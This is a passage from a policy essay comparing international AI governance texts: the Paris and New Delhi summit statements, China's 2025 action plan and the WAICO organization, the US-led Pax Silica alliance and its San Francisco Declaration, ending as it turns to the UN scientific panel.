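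One way to separate the explanations is to hold AI talks that exclude chip exports. In May 2026, when Washington and Beijing were preparing to resume talks, Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University, said in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* that discussing chip exports in separate meetings could improve the atmosphere. If export controls were the main obstacle in Geneva, talks that exclude them should get further, even if neither government changes its mind about what AI is for.

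## Paris and New Delhi: who signed, and what the texts left out

The United States refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, but endorsed the one from New Delhi a year later. Both hosts put the opportunities of AI ahead of its risks. The first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park, had been about AI safety, but France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and India chose the name AI Impact Summit. Vice-President JD Vance attended the Paris summit three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. Comparing the two texts gives some idea of what the United States had objected to in Paris.

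### The Paris statement

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, whereas Britain had capped its summit at 100 people. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to attract investment, and France announced commitments of more than €109 billion for AI.

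In the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the French president's office released on the last day, the signatories set six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on jobs and labour markets
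- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet"
- more coordination in international governance

The practical steps were modest. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. They also reaffirmed a promise to start a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance under the United Nations.

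The Paris statement contains very little about danger. Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", which covers problems such as disinformation. The statement does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, or the risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

This omission was not a concession to Washington. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, printed a 30 January draft that is almost identical to the final statement. The draft already lacked the safety content and included the words about inclusion and sustainability that the Americans reportedly disliked. Transformer attributes the omission to the organizers. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was no evidence for them.

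Published counts of the signatories differ slightly. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs, while the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, counts 60 national governments plus the EU and the African Union. The Élysée's first list had 73 entries, but it included Estonia twice and 15 organizations, among them the AI company Hugging Face, which leaves 57 states.

China, India and the United Arab Emirates signed. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that China's signature surprised some observers. But the text suited Beijing fairly well. The signatories cited UN resolutions and promised to help developing countries build their own AI, and at the Geneva talks China had asked for the UN to take a leading role. The signatories did not ask any government to test its companies' models. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing said China was willing to work with other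 countries on AI security, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

### Britain's refusal

The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but objected that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated this explanation five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, adding that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

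The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who found it hard to tell what exactly the British government disagreed with. According to PYMNTS, a government source said Britain had concerns about specific wording it could not change. DGA Group, a consultancy, thinks Britain saw the text as a step back from the Bletchley Declaration (*Paris AI Action Summit*, 2025).

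Others suspected that Britain was copying the United States. Downing Street denied this and told reporters that the statement did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

### Vance's speech

The United States did not give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that American officials objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. DGA Group lists similar complaints, including one about the United Nations. These accounts are all second-hand. The best official evidence is the speech Vance gave at the summit, which Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) transcribes.

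Vance began by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the administration would keep American AI the world's "gold standard" and the partner of choice for other countries. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that American AI had to stay free from ideological bias and could not become a tool of censorship, and that AI should create jobs for American workers.

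Part of his argument against safety regulation was that it can benefit companies that already dominate a market. These companies often ask for rules, he said, so governments should check whether a proposed safety rule protects the public or the company. He also thought safety was a distraction, and said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety."

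Most of Vance's complaints about rules concerned European law. He criticized the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, for making American companies police "so-called misinformation", and the EU's privacy law for burdening small firms. He said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. But he also called for "international regulatory regimes" that help people create AI instead of strangling it.

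He also warned against buying cheap technology from authoritarian governments, which he accused of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and military intelligence. He said any country that partnered with them would be letting them into its information infrastructure. He did not name China in these passages, but Hallam thinks he was referring to it.

### Vision, wording or rules

Vance's account of what AI is for is close to the one in China's AI Plus policy. He said that AI would make people "more productive, more prosperous and more free" and would never replace human beings. He said nearly all of its most immediate uses, in law, medicine and manufacturing, would help people do their work. He also wanted the United States to lead, with the most powerful systems built there using American chips.

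The European hosts shared much of his enthusiasm. Macron told the summit that he wanted to cut red tape, though he thought that without some regulation people would reject AI as unreliable. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and promised more investment. CSIS concludes that the Trump administration agreed with Macron's decision to talk less about risks and rights and more about opportunity. A different idea of AI's purpose therefore does little to explain the American refusal, although Washington may have disliked helping other countries catch up.

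The statement's wording may have mattered more. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, a University of Oxford commentary, suggests that some people might see "ideological bias" in a call for AI to be inclusive and to follow international frameworks. Vance mocked image generators that had portrayed George Washington as black, a complaint from American domestic politics. The Paris statement was also the first international document diplomats had drafted since Trump's return, according to Worldcrunch, a site that publishes translated journalism. Signing a text with "inclusive and sustainable" in its title would have been awkward for a new government campaigning against such language at home.

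A third possible reason for the US refusal is opposition to international rules. PYMNTS reports that a source close to the organizers told reporters the refusal was expected because the US resisted strict regulation. The Paris statement did not regulate anybody, so if American officials objected to rules, they were objecting to where the UN process might lead or to appearing to approve of European law.

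### The New Delhi Declaration

India's summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026. The official text, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, opens with the idea that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". It has seven pillars, and most of them come with a new voluntary initiative:

- Democratizing AI resources: more affordable access to AI and to the digital infrastructure it needs. A charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI is meant to promote this.
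- Economic growth and social good: wide adoption of AI, including open-source applications where appropriate. Countries can copy successful uses from a shared collection.
- Secure and trusted AI: a "Trusted AI Commons" where anyone can find tools, benchmarks and examples of good practice.
- Science: fewer barriers to research infrastructure, and a network that links scientific institutions.
- Access for social empowerment: a platform for exchanging ways to bring AI services to all parts of society.
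- Human capital: training for workers and public officials, with guiding principles on reskilling.
- Resilience, innovation and efficiency: AI systems that use less energy, again with guiding principles.

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in this short text. Governments only "take note" of most of the initiatives, a diplomatic phrase that lets them acknowledge a document without promising to use it. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the text.

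Governments also agreed to work towards a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty", and the charter on access respects national laws. India could read the sovereignty phrase as support for building its own AI, and the United States could read it as a promise that no international body would restrict American companies. Either government could agree to the phrase without accepting the other's reading.

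The official list has 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Earlier reports gave lower numbers because more governments joined later. On 20 February, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 70 had signed and that he was delaying publication by a day to "maximise the number", according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to ‘maximise’ signatories*. The next day he announced 86 countries and two international organizations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Vikaspedia, an Indian information portal, later gave a total of 91.

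The extra day does not seem to have changed the text. The draft that the Council of the EU sent to member states on 10 February, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final version almost word for word. The endorsers include the United States, China and Britain. Russia and Ukraine also signed, as did Iran and Israel, which suggests that governments had to concede little to sign.

### What the Americans, the Chinese and the companies did in New Delhi

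Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, represented the United States. Shortly before India announced the American endorsement, he told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Intelligibberish's blog post *75 Nations Sign the Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), the source of the quotation, treats the endorsement as contradicting his statement.

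The US endorsement is compatible with Kratsios's statement if he meant binding rules or an international regulator. Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, takes the endorsement as a sign that the United States may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal structures for governing AI. American officials also promoted US chips, cloud services and models as a way for other countries to build "sovereign" AI. In their view, a partner country becomes more independent by buying American technology, which would suit the White House's export policy.

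The United States made its preferences clearer in a separate declaration with India, in which the two governments promised to pursue an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation" (Free Malaysia Today, 2026). India also joined Pax Silica, the US-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, during the summit.

China endorsed the declaration but hardly took part in the summit. One participant called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent" in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, which notes that the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year. Beijing may also have been reluctant to help a rival present itself as the leader of the developing world, but the holiday is enough to explain the low turnout.

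Frontier AI companies made two voluntary commitments at the New Delhi summit (Fortune, 2026). They promised to share anonymized information about how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs and the economy. They also promised to improve how they test AI in different languages and cultural settings. Both commitments could be useful to India, where a model that works well in English may fail many users. Neither deals with the severe risks that sixteen companies had promised to address in Seoul.

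### What changed between the texts

The table compares the two texts on the subjects that American officials reportedly objected to, and on several others.

| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | "Inclusive" in the title; "diversity of the AI ecosystem" | Neither word; affordable access for all countries |
| Environment | AI "sustainable for people and the planet"; an observatory on energy use | Energy-efficient systems; voluntary principles |
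| International bodies | Names the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the EU and others | "Existing international and other initiatives" |
| Global governance | More coordination; a UN dialogue and scientific panel | No mention of governance; respect for national sovereignty |
| Rights | Human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity | No mention |
| Market power | Avoid market concentration | No mention |
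| Safety | "Safe" AI; praise for Bletchley and Seoul; risks to information integrity | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI; voluntary measures led by industry |

The New Delhi text dropped or greatly weakened everything that reportedly bothered the Americans in Paris. It removed the disputed words and the references to global governance at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each had mattered. Kratsios's remark suggests that governance mattered a good deal. But the text still mentioned energy use, with "efficient" in place of "sustainable", so at least some of the objection was probably to wording.

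The comparison between Paris and New Delhi counts against the idea that different visions of AI are the main obstacle to agreement. Seven months after calling for dominance in its Action Plan, the White House endorsed the New Delhi declaration about sharing AI's benefits with all of humanity. American ambitions had not shrunk since Paris, but the text no longer contained much that could constrain them.

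Britain's behaviour is more puzzling, because it rejected the Paris statement as unclear on global governance and weak on national security, then endorsed a New Delhi declaration that mentions neither. It may simply have lowered its expectations. The new emphasis on security may also have appealed to British officials, who had renamed their AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after Paris. A simpler explanation is that Britain preferred not to sign without the United States, which declined in Paris and signed in New Delhi. Two decisions are not enough to establish this, and the government denied that it was the reason in Paris.

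### Shared benefit and the missing dangers

Supporters of the New Delhi approach can point to the list of 90 countries. Most governments have no frontier AI company to regulate, and many have more immediate worries about cost, skills and electricity. A declaration that addresses those worries gives them a reason to take part. Already belonging to the process may help if they later have to agree on safety rules.

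A vision of shared benefit was not enough to bring in the United States. The Paris signatories had expressed much the same vision, promising to reduce digital divides and help developing countries, and the United States refused to sign. It signed in New Delhi, after the text had dropped the references to global governance, inclusion and rights. The broad vision made it easier for many countries to join, but removing disputed language probably did more to win over the United States.

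Critics think the agreement also lost its value. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research organization critical of large technology companies, told AFP that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises". She took the American endorsement as evidence that the AI industry approved of the agenda. *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group that studies digital threats, calls the principles a possible starting point. But it says that governments created no way to hold each other accountable for them and should use the UN dialogue to do so.

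The critics are right about the content of the New Delhi Declaration. It never uses the words "safety" or "risk", and its closest thing to a warning is a line about understanding "potential security aspects". It is less clear that governments dropped safety language to win wider agreement. Most of it disappeared in Paris, where the organizers gained nothing from the United States in return. American preferences may have played a part in New Delhi, where the little that remained disappeared. The draft of 10 February was already a revised version, so India could have made changes for the Americans before then.

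The Bletchley Declaration covered both shared benefits and catastrophic harm, which is also evidence that governments did not have to choose between the two. But it was the Biden administration that signed it in 2023, and Vance's speech makes it doubtful that the Trump administration would have signed something similar.

The hosts' aims better explain the missing safety content. France wanted investment, and India wanted access to AI and wide use of it, so each organized its summit around those goals. A host can prevent a safety agreement without rejecting one, by leaving the subject off the agenda. Its vision of what AI is for can therefore obstruct an agreement before negotiations begin. This obstacle is fairly easy to get around, because governments that care about severe risks can meet elsewhere or wait for another host.

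The American refusal to sign in Paris is weak evidence about whether the Trump administration would reject an agreement on severe risks, because neither France nor India asked it to sign one.

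## China's Global AI Governance Action Plan and the organization it led to

The hosts of the Paris and New Delhi summits left severe dangers out of their texts. Between the two summits, on 26 July 2025, China released its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Like those texts, the plan put the benefits of AI first, but it included a measure on safety. A year later, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed.

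China's government wants AI mainly for development, and these texts describe how it would like the world to govern AI. If that purpose conflicts with a safety agreement, there should be signs of the conflict in the texts.

### The thirteen measures

The plan opens by calling AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". To economists, a public good is something that everyone can use without leaving less for others, such as the light from a lighthouse. AI fits this definition poorly, because a company can charge for its model or cut off access, and two customers cannot buy the same chip. Chinese officials seem to use the term more loosely, to mean that countries should share AI widely and that China will supply some of it.

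The plan's principles include respect for national sovereignty, alignment with development goals, and "safety and controllability". Its thirteen measures fall roughly into four groups.

| Group | Measures | What governments would do |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 1, 2, 3, 9, 12 | Support innovation; use AI in factories, farms, schools and public services; train people in poorer countries |
| Infrastructure | 4, 5, 6, 7 | Build data centres, networks and clean power; share open-source software and data; save energy and water |
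| Safety | 10 | Assess risks, test systems and share information about threats |
| Institutions | 8, 11, 13 | Agree on technical standards, work through the UN, and keep companies and researchers in contact |

The plan also calls for regular safety assessments of AI in public services (Measure 9). In Measure 12, on help for developing countries, it suggests that governments recognize each other's safety assessments, so that a developer might not have to repeat the same tests in every country.

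The plan sets no deadlines or budget, makes no one responsible for carrying it out, and has no signatories. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, more than 1,500 leading figures from 73 countries and regions attended the conference, but attending did not commit their governments to the plan.

### What the safety measure asks for

Under measure 10, governments would carry out "timely risk assessment" and work towards a widely recognized framework for AI safety. They would explore "categorized and tiered management", which means stricter rules for riskier systems. A program that helps diagnose cancer, for example, might face more checks than one that recommends films. Governments would also build a system for testing AI, share information about threats and prepare emergency responses.

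The measure calls for more research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. The White House proposed the same kind of research in its own action plan that month.

Measure 10 warns against "misuse and abuse" but does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI that escapes human control. It does not set a level of ability at which a model would become too dangerous to release, limit what companies or states may train, or provide for verification. The plan never mentions superintelligence or AGI.

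The plan is therefore a shallow text, and it describes the danger less clearly than the Bletchley Declaration, which China had accepted. Its practical suggestions to share information about threats and plan for emergencies are a little more useful, because two governments that did both would already have much of what they need for an incident channel.

### From the 2023 Initiative to WAICO

The plan belongs to a series of Chinese proposals that began with Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. In a speech at the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, Xi listed what China had done since then (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). He said it had won consensus at the UN General Assembly for a resolution on AI capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack skills and equipment. It had also published an action plan for capacity-building, extended AI Plus to international cooperation,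 and proposed creating WAICO.

Most of this concerns access to AI rather than its dangers. The United States under Joe Biden had also supported wider access by co-sponsoring the UN resolution.

The 2025 plan does not mention WAICO, which Premier Li Qiang proposed at the conference on the day the plan came out. Xi repeated the proposal at the APEC summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025 and said he hoped the organization would help countries cooperate on development strategies, rules and technical standards, Fudan University reports. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, had said that WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

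No country formally announced that it would join WAICO until the signing on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. Its founding aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

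In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making different countries' systems work together, and supporting open-source AI. Neither the ministry nor the RCC mentions inspections or limits on AI development.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative and said every nation needed a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence gave WAICO some standing, but it is not a UN body. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), relaying a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes it as an attempt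 to shape governance outside the UN system. Under the founding agreement, WAICO is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter.

### Who joined

The 29 original signatories included China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. Reuters, in *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, counted ten African countries among them. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November there were 38 signatories, and China counts them all as founding members. The table lists 24 of the 38.

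| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Cameroon, Ethiopia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

The United States did not sign, and neither did any other G7 member or any EU state, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out. The Shanghai Municipal Government says in *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) that 102 countries and international organizations sent official representatives to the conference, so many governments probably attended without signing.

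China has since tried to recruit richer members. It invited the European Commission to join the organization, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which relays a report from Brussels. The EU had already joined the American-led Pax Silica. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that China hoped the United States would join too, as its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote in the People's Daily shortly before the November 2026 APEC summit in Shenzhen.

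### Xi's speech and the plans of July 2026

In his 17 July speech, Xi went further on safety than the 2025 plan. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and later asked for better measures "to forestall loss of control".

In a comment for Stanford University's DigiChina *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of Germany's Mercator Institute for China Studies takes this to be Xi's first known reference to a loss of control specific to AI. But she warns that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including the Party's political control and a preference for domestic technology. She isn't sure that China's leaders share the fear, common among Western safety researchers, that an AI system might pursue aims its makers did not intend.

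Immediately after calling for human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. The Business Times interprets this as a rebuke of American policy. The most likely target is the US export controls, which Washington justifies on security grounds.

He also made some specific promises for the next five years:

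- 5,000 places for people from developing countries in AI training and seminars
- centres for applying AI, set up with regional groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations
- an AI weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries

The training offer is modest. It comes to 1,000 places a year, or ten for each country if a hundred countries shared them equally.

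Chinese officials released two more action plans the same day. China's main economic planning agency and other departments issued one on international cooperation in eight areas, including data, computing power, open-source development and training. It encourages countries to build open-source AI communities together, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

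The other plan, developed under the guidance of China's industry ministry, concerns the ethics of AI. It calls for oversight of AI systems from development through use, and for regulation based on risk. It also supports research on explaining AI decisions, protecting privacy and reducing bias, according to CADE Project's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance*. But each country would choose an approach suited to its own circumstances, so the plan leaves governments about as free as the Bletchley Declaration did.

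### Help for developing countries

The Chinese government presents WAICO as a programme for poorer countries. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in November 2026 that it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. He added that China had been the first to ratify the agreement establishing WAICO, as a sign of its commitment, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

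The texts largely support this account. Development takes up more of the 2025 plan than any other subject, and Xi's promises would benefit farmers who need storm warnings, whether or not China also gains. Other countries also want what China is offering. Most countries have no frontier AI companies, and Johanna Costigan of DigiChina argues that their leaders will probably take an offer of access more seriously than Washington does. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran called for affordable access to models and computing power at WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing.

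However, the 2025 plan makes no commitments to particular countries, and the offers Xi made a year later are small compared with the needs they are meant to meet. Costigan also doubts that China would put its promises of equality and diversity above its political interests. For example, Taiwan is developing a language model trained on local data to reduce its dependence on Chinese models, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that, even though it praises cultural diversity in AI.

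### Influence over the rules

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to get developing countries to use Chinese AI. She thinks China's popular open-source models give it a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology, especially while the United States offers few cheap, open alternatives. American policy has left room for such a bid. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement, and its delegate in New Delhi rejected global governance of AI outright.

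WAICO's work on technical standards fits her account. If members agreed on standards that suited Chinese products, their hospitals and ministries would find it easier to buy from Chinese companies and expensive to switch later. WAICO would not need the power to give orders for this to happen, as The Business Times also argues.

Some evidence points the other way. In its 2025 plan, China supports existing standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and calls the UN the "main channel" for digital governance. If WAICO gets systems from different countries to work together, members might find it easier to leave a Chinese supplier. Schaefer herself notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies have not been especially successful, and she wants to see a broader range of countries join before she concludes that this one is gaining influence.

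China could be helping poorer countries and seeking influence over them at the same time. The United States has similar hopes for its own AI exports. If Washington stays out of WAICO to stop Chinese standards from spreading, the two governments are in conflict because each wants the world to run on its own technology.

### An opening for safety talks

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, noted that Xi gave the risks of AI a prominent place in his speech. Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end or mention it briefly among other topics. Lu thinks they considered danger from the most capable models remote while Chinese models lagged behind. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, she says, Beijing has more reason to show that it shares international concerns. She sees a possible opening for talks with the United States but does not say whether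 words will lead to action.

The texts partly support Lu. In 2025 the plan had one general measure on safety, and in 2026 Xi spoke of loss of control. His account of what AI is for changed very little in that time, and he praised AI Plus in the same speech. So it seems a government can become more worried about AI without giving up its hopes for it. In the worked game, the added worry alone made restraint more attractive to an ambitious state.

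Chinese leaders may have changed only what they say. According to Lu, China still regulates applications more heavily than the underlying models, on which it imposes modest requirements. Xi was also speaking to foreign governments whose approval he wanted. Stricter testing of Chinese models before release, which Schaefer expects, would be better evidence of concern than another speech.

WAICO is a poor forum for an agreement on frontier AI. Most of its members have no company that could build a frontier system, and the United States, which has the strongest models, is not a member. The presence of some members would also make it awkward for the United States to join. At the Beijing meeting, an Iranian official blamed American and Israeli military AI for the deaths of 168 students at a school in Iran.

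### What the United States could sign

The United States would be unlikely to endorse the whole 2025 plan. In measure 2, China asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", which would undermine American export controls. Measure 11 makes the UN the main channel, which the Trump administration would probably oppose too.

But two governments do not need either of these to warn each other about accidents. They could adopt risk assessment, information sharing and emergency response from measure 10 without the rest. Nothing in that measure obviously conflicts with American policy. The language of shared benefit should not be a problem either, since the United States accepted similar words in New Delhi.

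Deeper agreements would conflict more with the plan. Its emphasis on adoption fits badly with long tests before deployment, and governments could cite its principle of respect for sovereignty to refuse inspections. China has also rejected calls for a general slowdown.

Open-source AI may cause the most difficulty. In measure 5, China encourages developers to share software and technical resources across borders, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. The plan leaves some room for limits. It calls for safety guidelines for open-source communities and for the open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology, so China could classify the most dangerous models as sensitive without abandoning the plan. Arcesati cites media reports that Beijing may restrict access to some Chinese open-source models, though she can't tell whether it fears the models or the loss of valuable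 know-how.

China could also tie a safety agreement to its other demands. Soviet negotiators did this in 1962, when they would not separate a hotline from general disarmament. Xi's call for human control and his complaint about national security would make this easy, and China had already raised American restrictions at the Geneva talks. If Beijing refused to discuss accidents until Washington lifted its chip controls, its desire for development would obstruct even a shallow agreement. But two months after Xi's speech, the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel.

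## Sovereign AI, Pax Silica and the United Nations panel

While China was recruiting members for WAICO, the United States was building an alliance called Pax Silica. The two groups could become camps with separate rules. Zhang describes an American approach that organizes cooperation through trusted networks and managed access, and a Chinese approach that emphasizes spreading technology and helping countries develop. Zhang sees a danger that AI governance will split into "competing international systems". A government that wants AI under its own control would then have to choose both a supplier and a set of rules.

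### Pax Silica

Seven countries signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace") in Washington in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. They wanted to secure everything AI physically depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories by August 2026.

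The State Department called Pax Silica a "positive-sum partnership" that was "not about isolating others", according to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. Supporters often describe it more bluntly. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes the aim as building resilient supply chains and preventing China and Russia from dominating these technologies. It also reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and finds few tangible results so far.

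Some Indian commentators and opposition politicians complained that India was not among the founders. India joined on 20 February 2026, at the end of its own AI summit. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, the Indian press presented Pax Silica mainly as a chip alliance, while others saw a "club" whose members could cut off supplies. The State Department had always said that Pax Silica was more about AI than about chips. India did not have to abandon its plan for its own AI, and it may have joined partly to get the hardware the plan requires.

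The group has also taken a position on regulation. At its second summit, in June 2026, 35 governments signed a separate statement on AI. They promised to prefer pro-growth policies to strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). They could still test frontier models for dangerous abilities, but mandatory limits would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

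### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the seven founders plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India, which had joined in January or February. They signed it at a "Founders Retreat", so other members may have been absent because they were not invited.

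The ten governments affirmed that economic security is fundamental to national security, and agreed on what they should protect. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text, which describes two categories. Sensitive technologies include goods, software and knowledge that would give hostile actors a military advantage or undue economic leverage if they stole them. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, power supplies and communications networks that AI supply chains need. The signatories called protecting both a "shared endeavor" and resolved to set up working groups. The State Department listed five proposed subjects:

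- policies that favour innovation
- use of AI in key sectors
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- "safe harbors" and hubs for supply chain security
- the security and resilience of AI

The text makes no other commitments and includes no deadlines, budget or inspections. Three days after the signing, the Emirati state news agency still described the working groups as proposals, and said the participants had discussed what the groups could deliver in six months (WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026)).

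The signatories promised nothing about testing models or keeping AI under human control. Better protection against model theft could still help a future safety agreement, since limiting what a company may release achieves little if someone can steal the model.

A footnote to the declaration explains that for some participants "super intelligence" means "artificial intelligence". The American government uses this new term as a name for AI in general, so the drafters could accommodate it without anyone having to accept a different goal. The signatories do have different goals. The United States wants primacy, while India and the Emirates want more control over their own AI. But all of them need a secure supply of chips, and that was enough for a shallow agreement.

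Asked about the declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings. She added that Beijing and Washington were still in contact about the coming meeting between Trump and Xi, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports.

### Who belongs to what

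| Text | Signatories | US | China | What governments agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 25 by August 2026 | Yes | No | Secure the supply chains behind AI |
| AI statement, June 2026 | 35 | Yes | No | Favour growth over strict regulation |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Yes | No | Protect technology and infrastructure |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | 38 by November 2026 | No | Yes | Cooperate on AI standards, access and governance |
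| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 92 | Yes | Yes | Support shared benefits and voluntary initiatives |

The two camps overlap. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan joined both, with the same minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signing each time. *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy* (Kemelova, 2026) places the Pax Silica signing in Washington in late June. Madiyev then went to Shanghai on 16 July to sign the WAICO agreement, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. At least one published list also counts Singapore as a member of both groups.

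Indonesia, a WAICO founder, has not joined Pax Silica but may benefit from it. Bean writes that an American-funded project to modernize ports and customs will start in Panama, and that its planned second phase includes Indonesia. The division also isn't regional, since seven of the ten San Francisco signatories are in Asia, as are twelve of WAICO's 29 founders, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

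Members of both camps also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

These overlaps suggest that many governments see both groups as sources of technology and investment, and can draw on both as long as neither demands much. The overlaps do not show that a government could stay in both if the rules became stricter. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, whose signatories want to keep sensitive technology away from hostile actors. If it signed a binding version, the United States might ask it to withhold some technology from its WAICO partners. The groups could therefore become a bigger obstacle to agreements on AI safety as they require more of their members.

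### The panel and the Dialogue

The United Nations is a forum that both camps already belong to. In August 2025 its General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through a resolution adopted without a vote.

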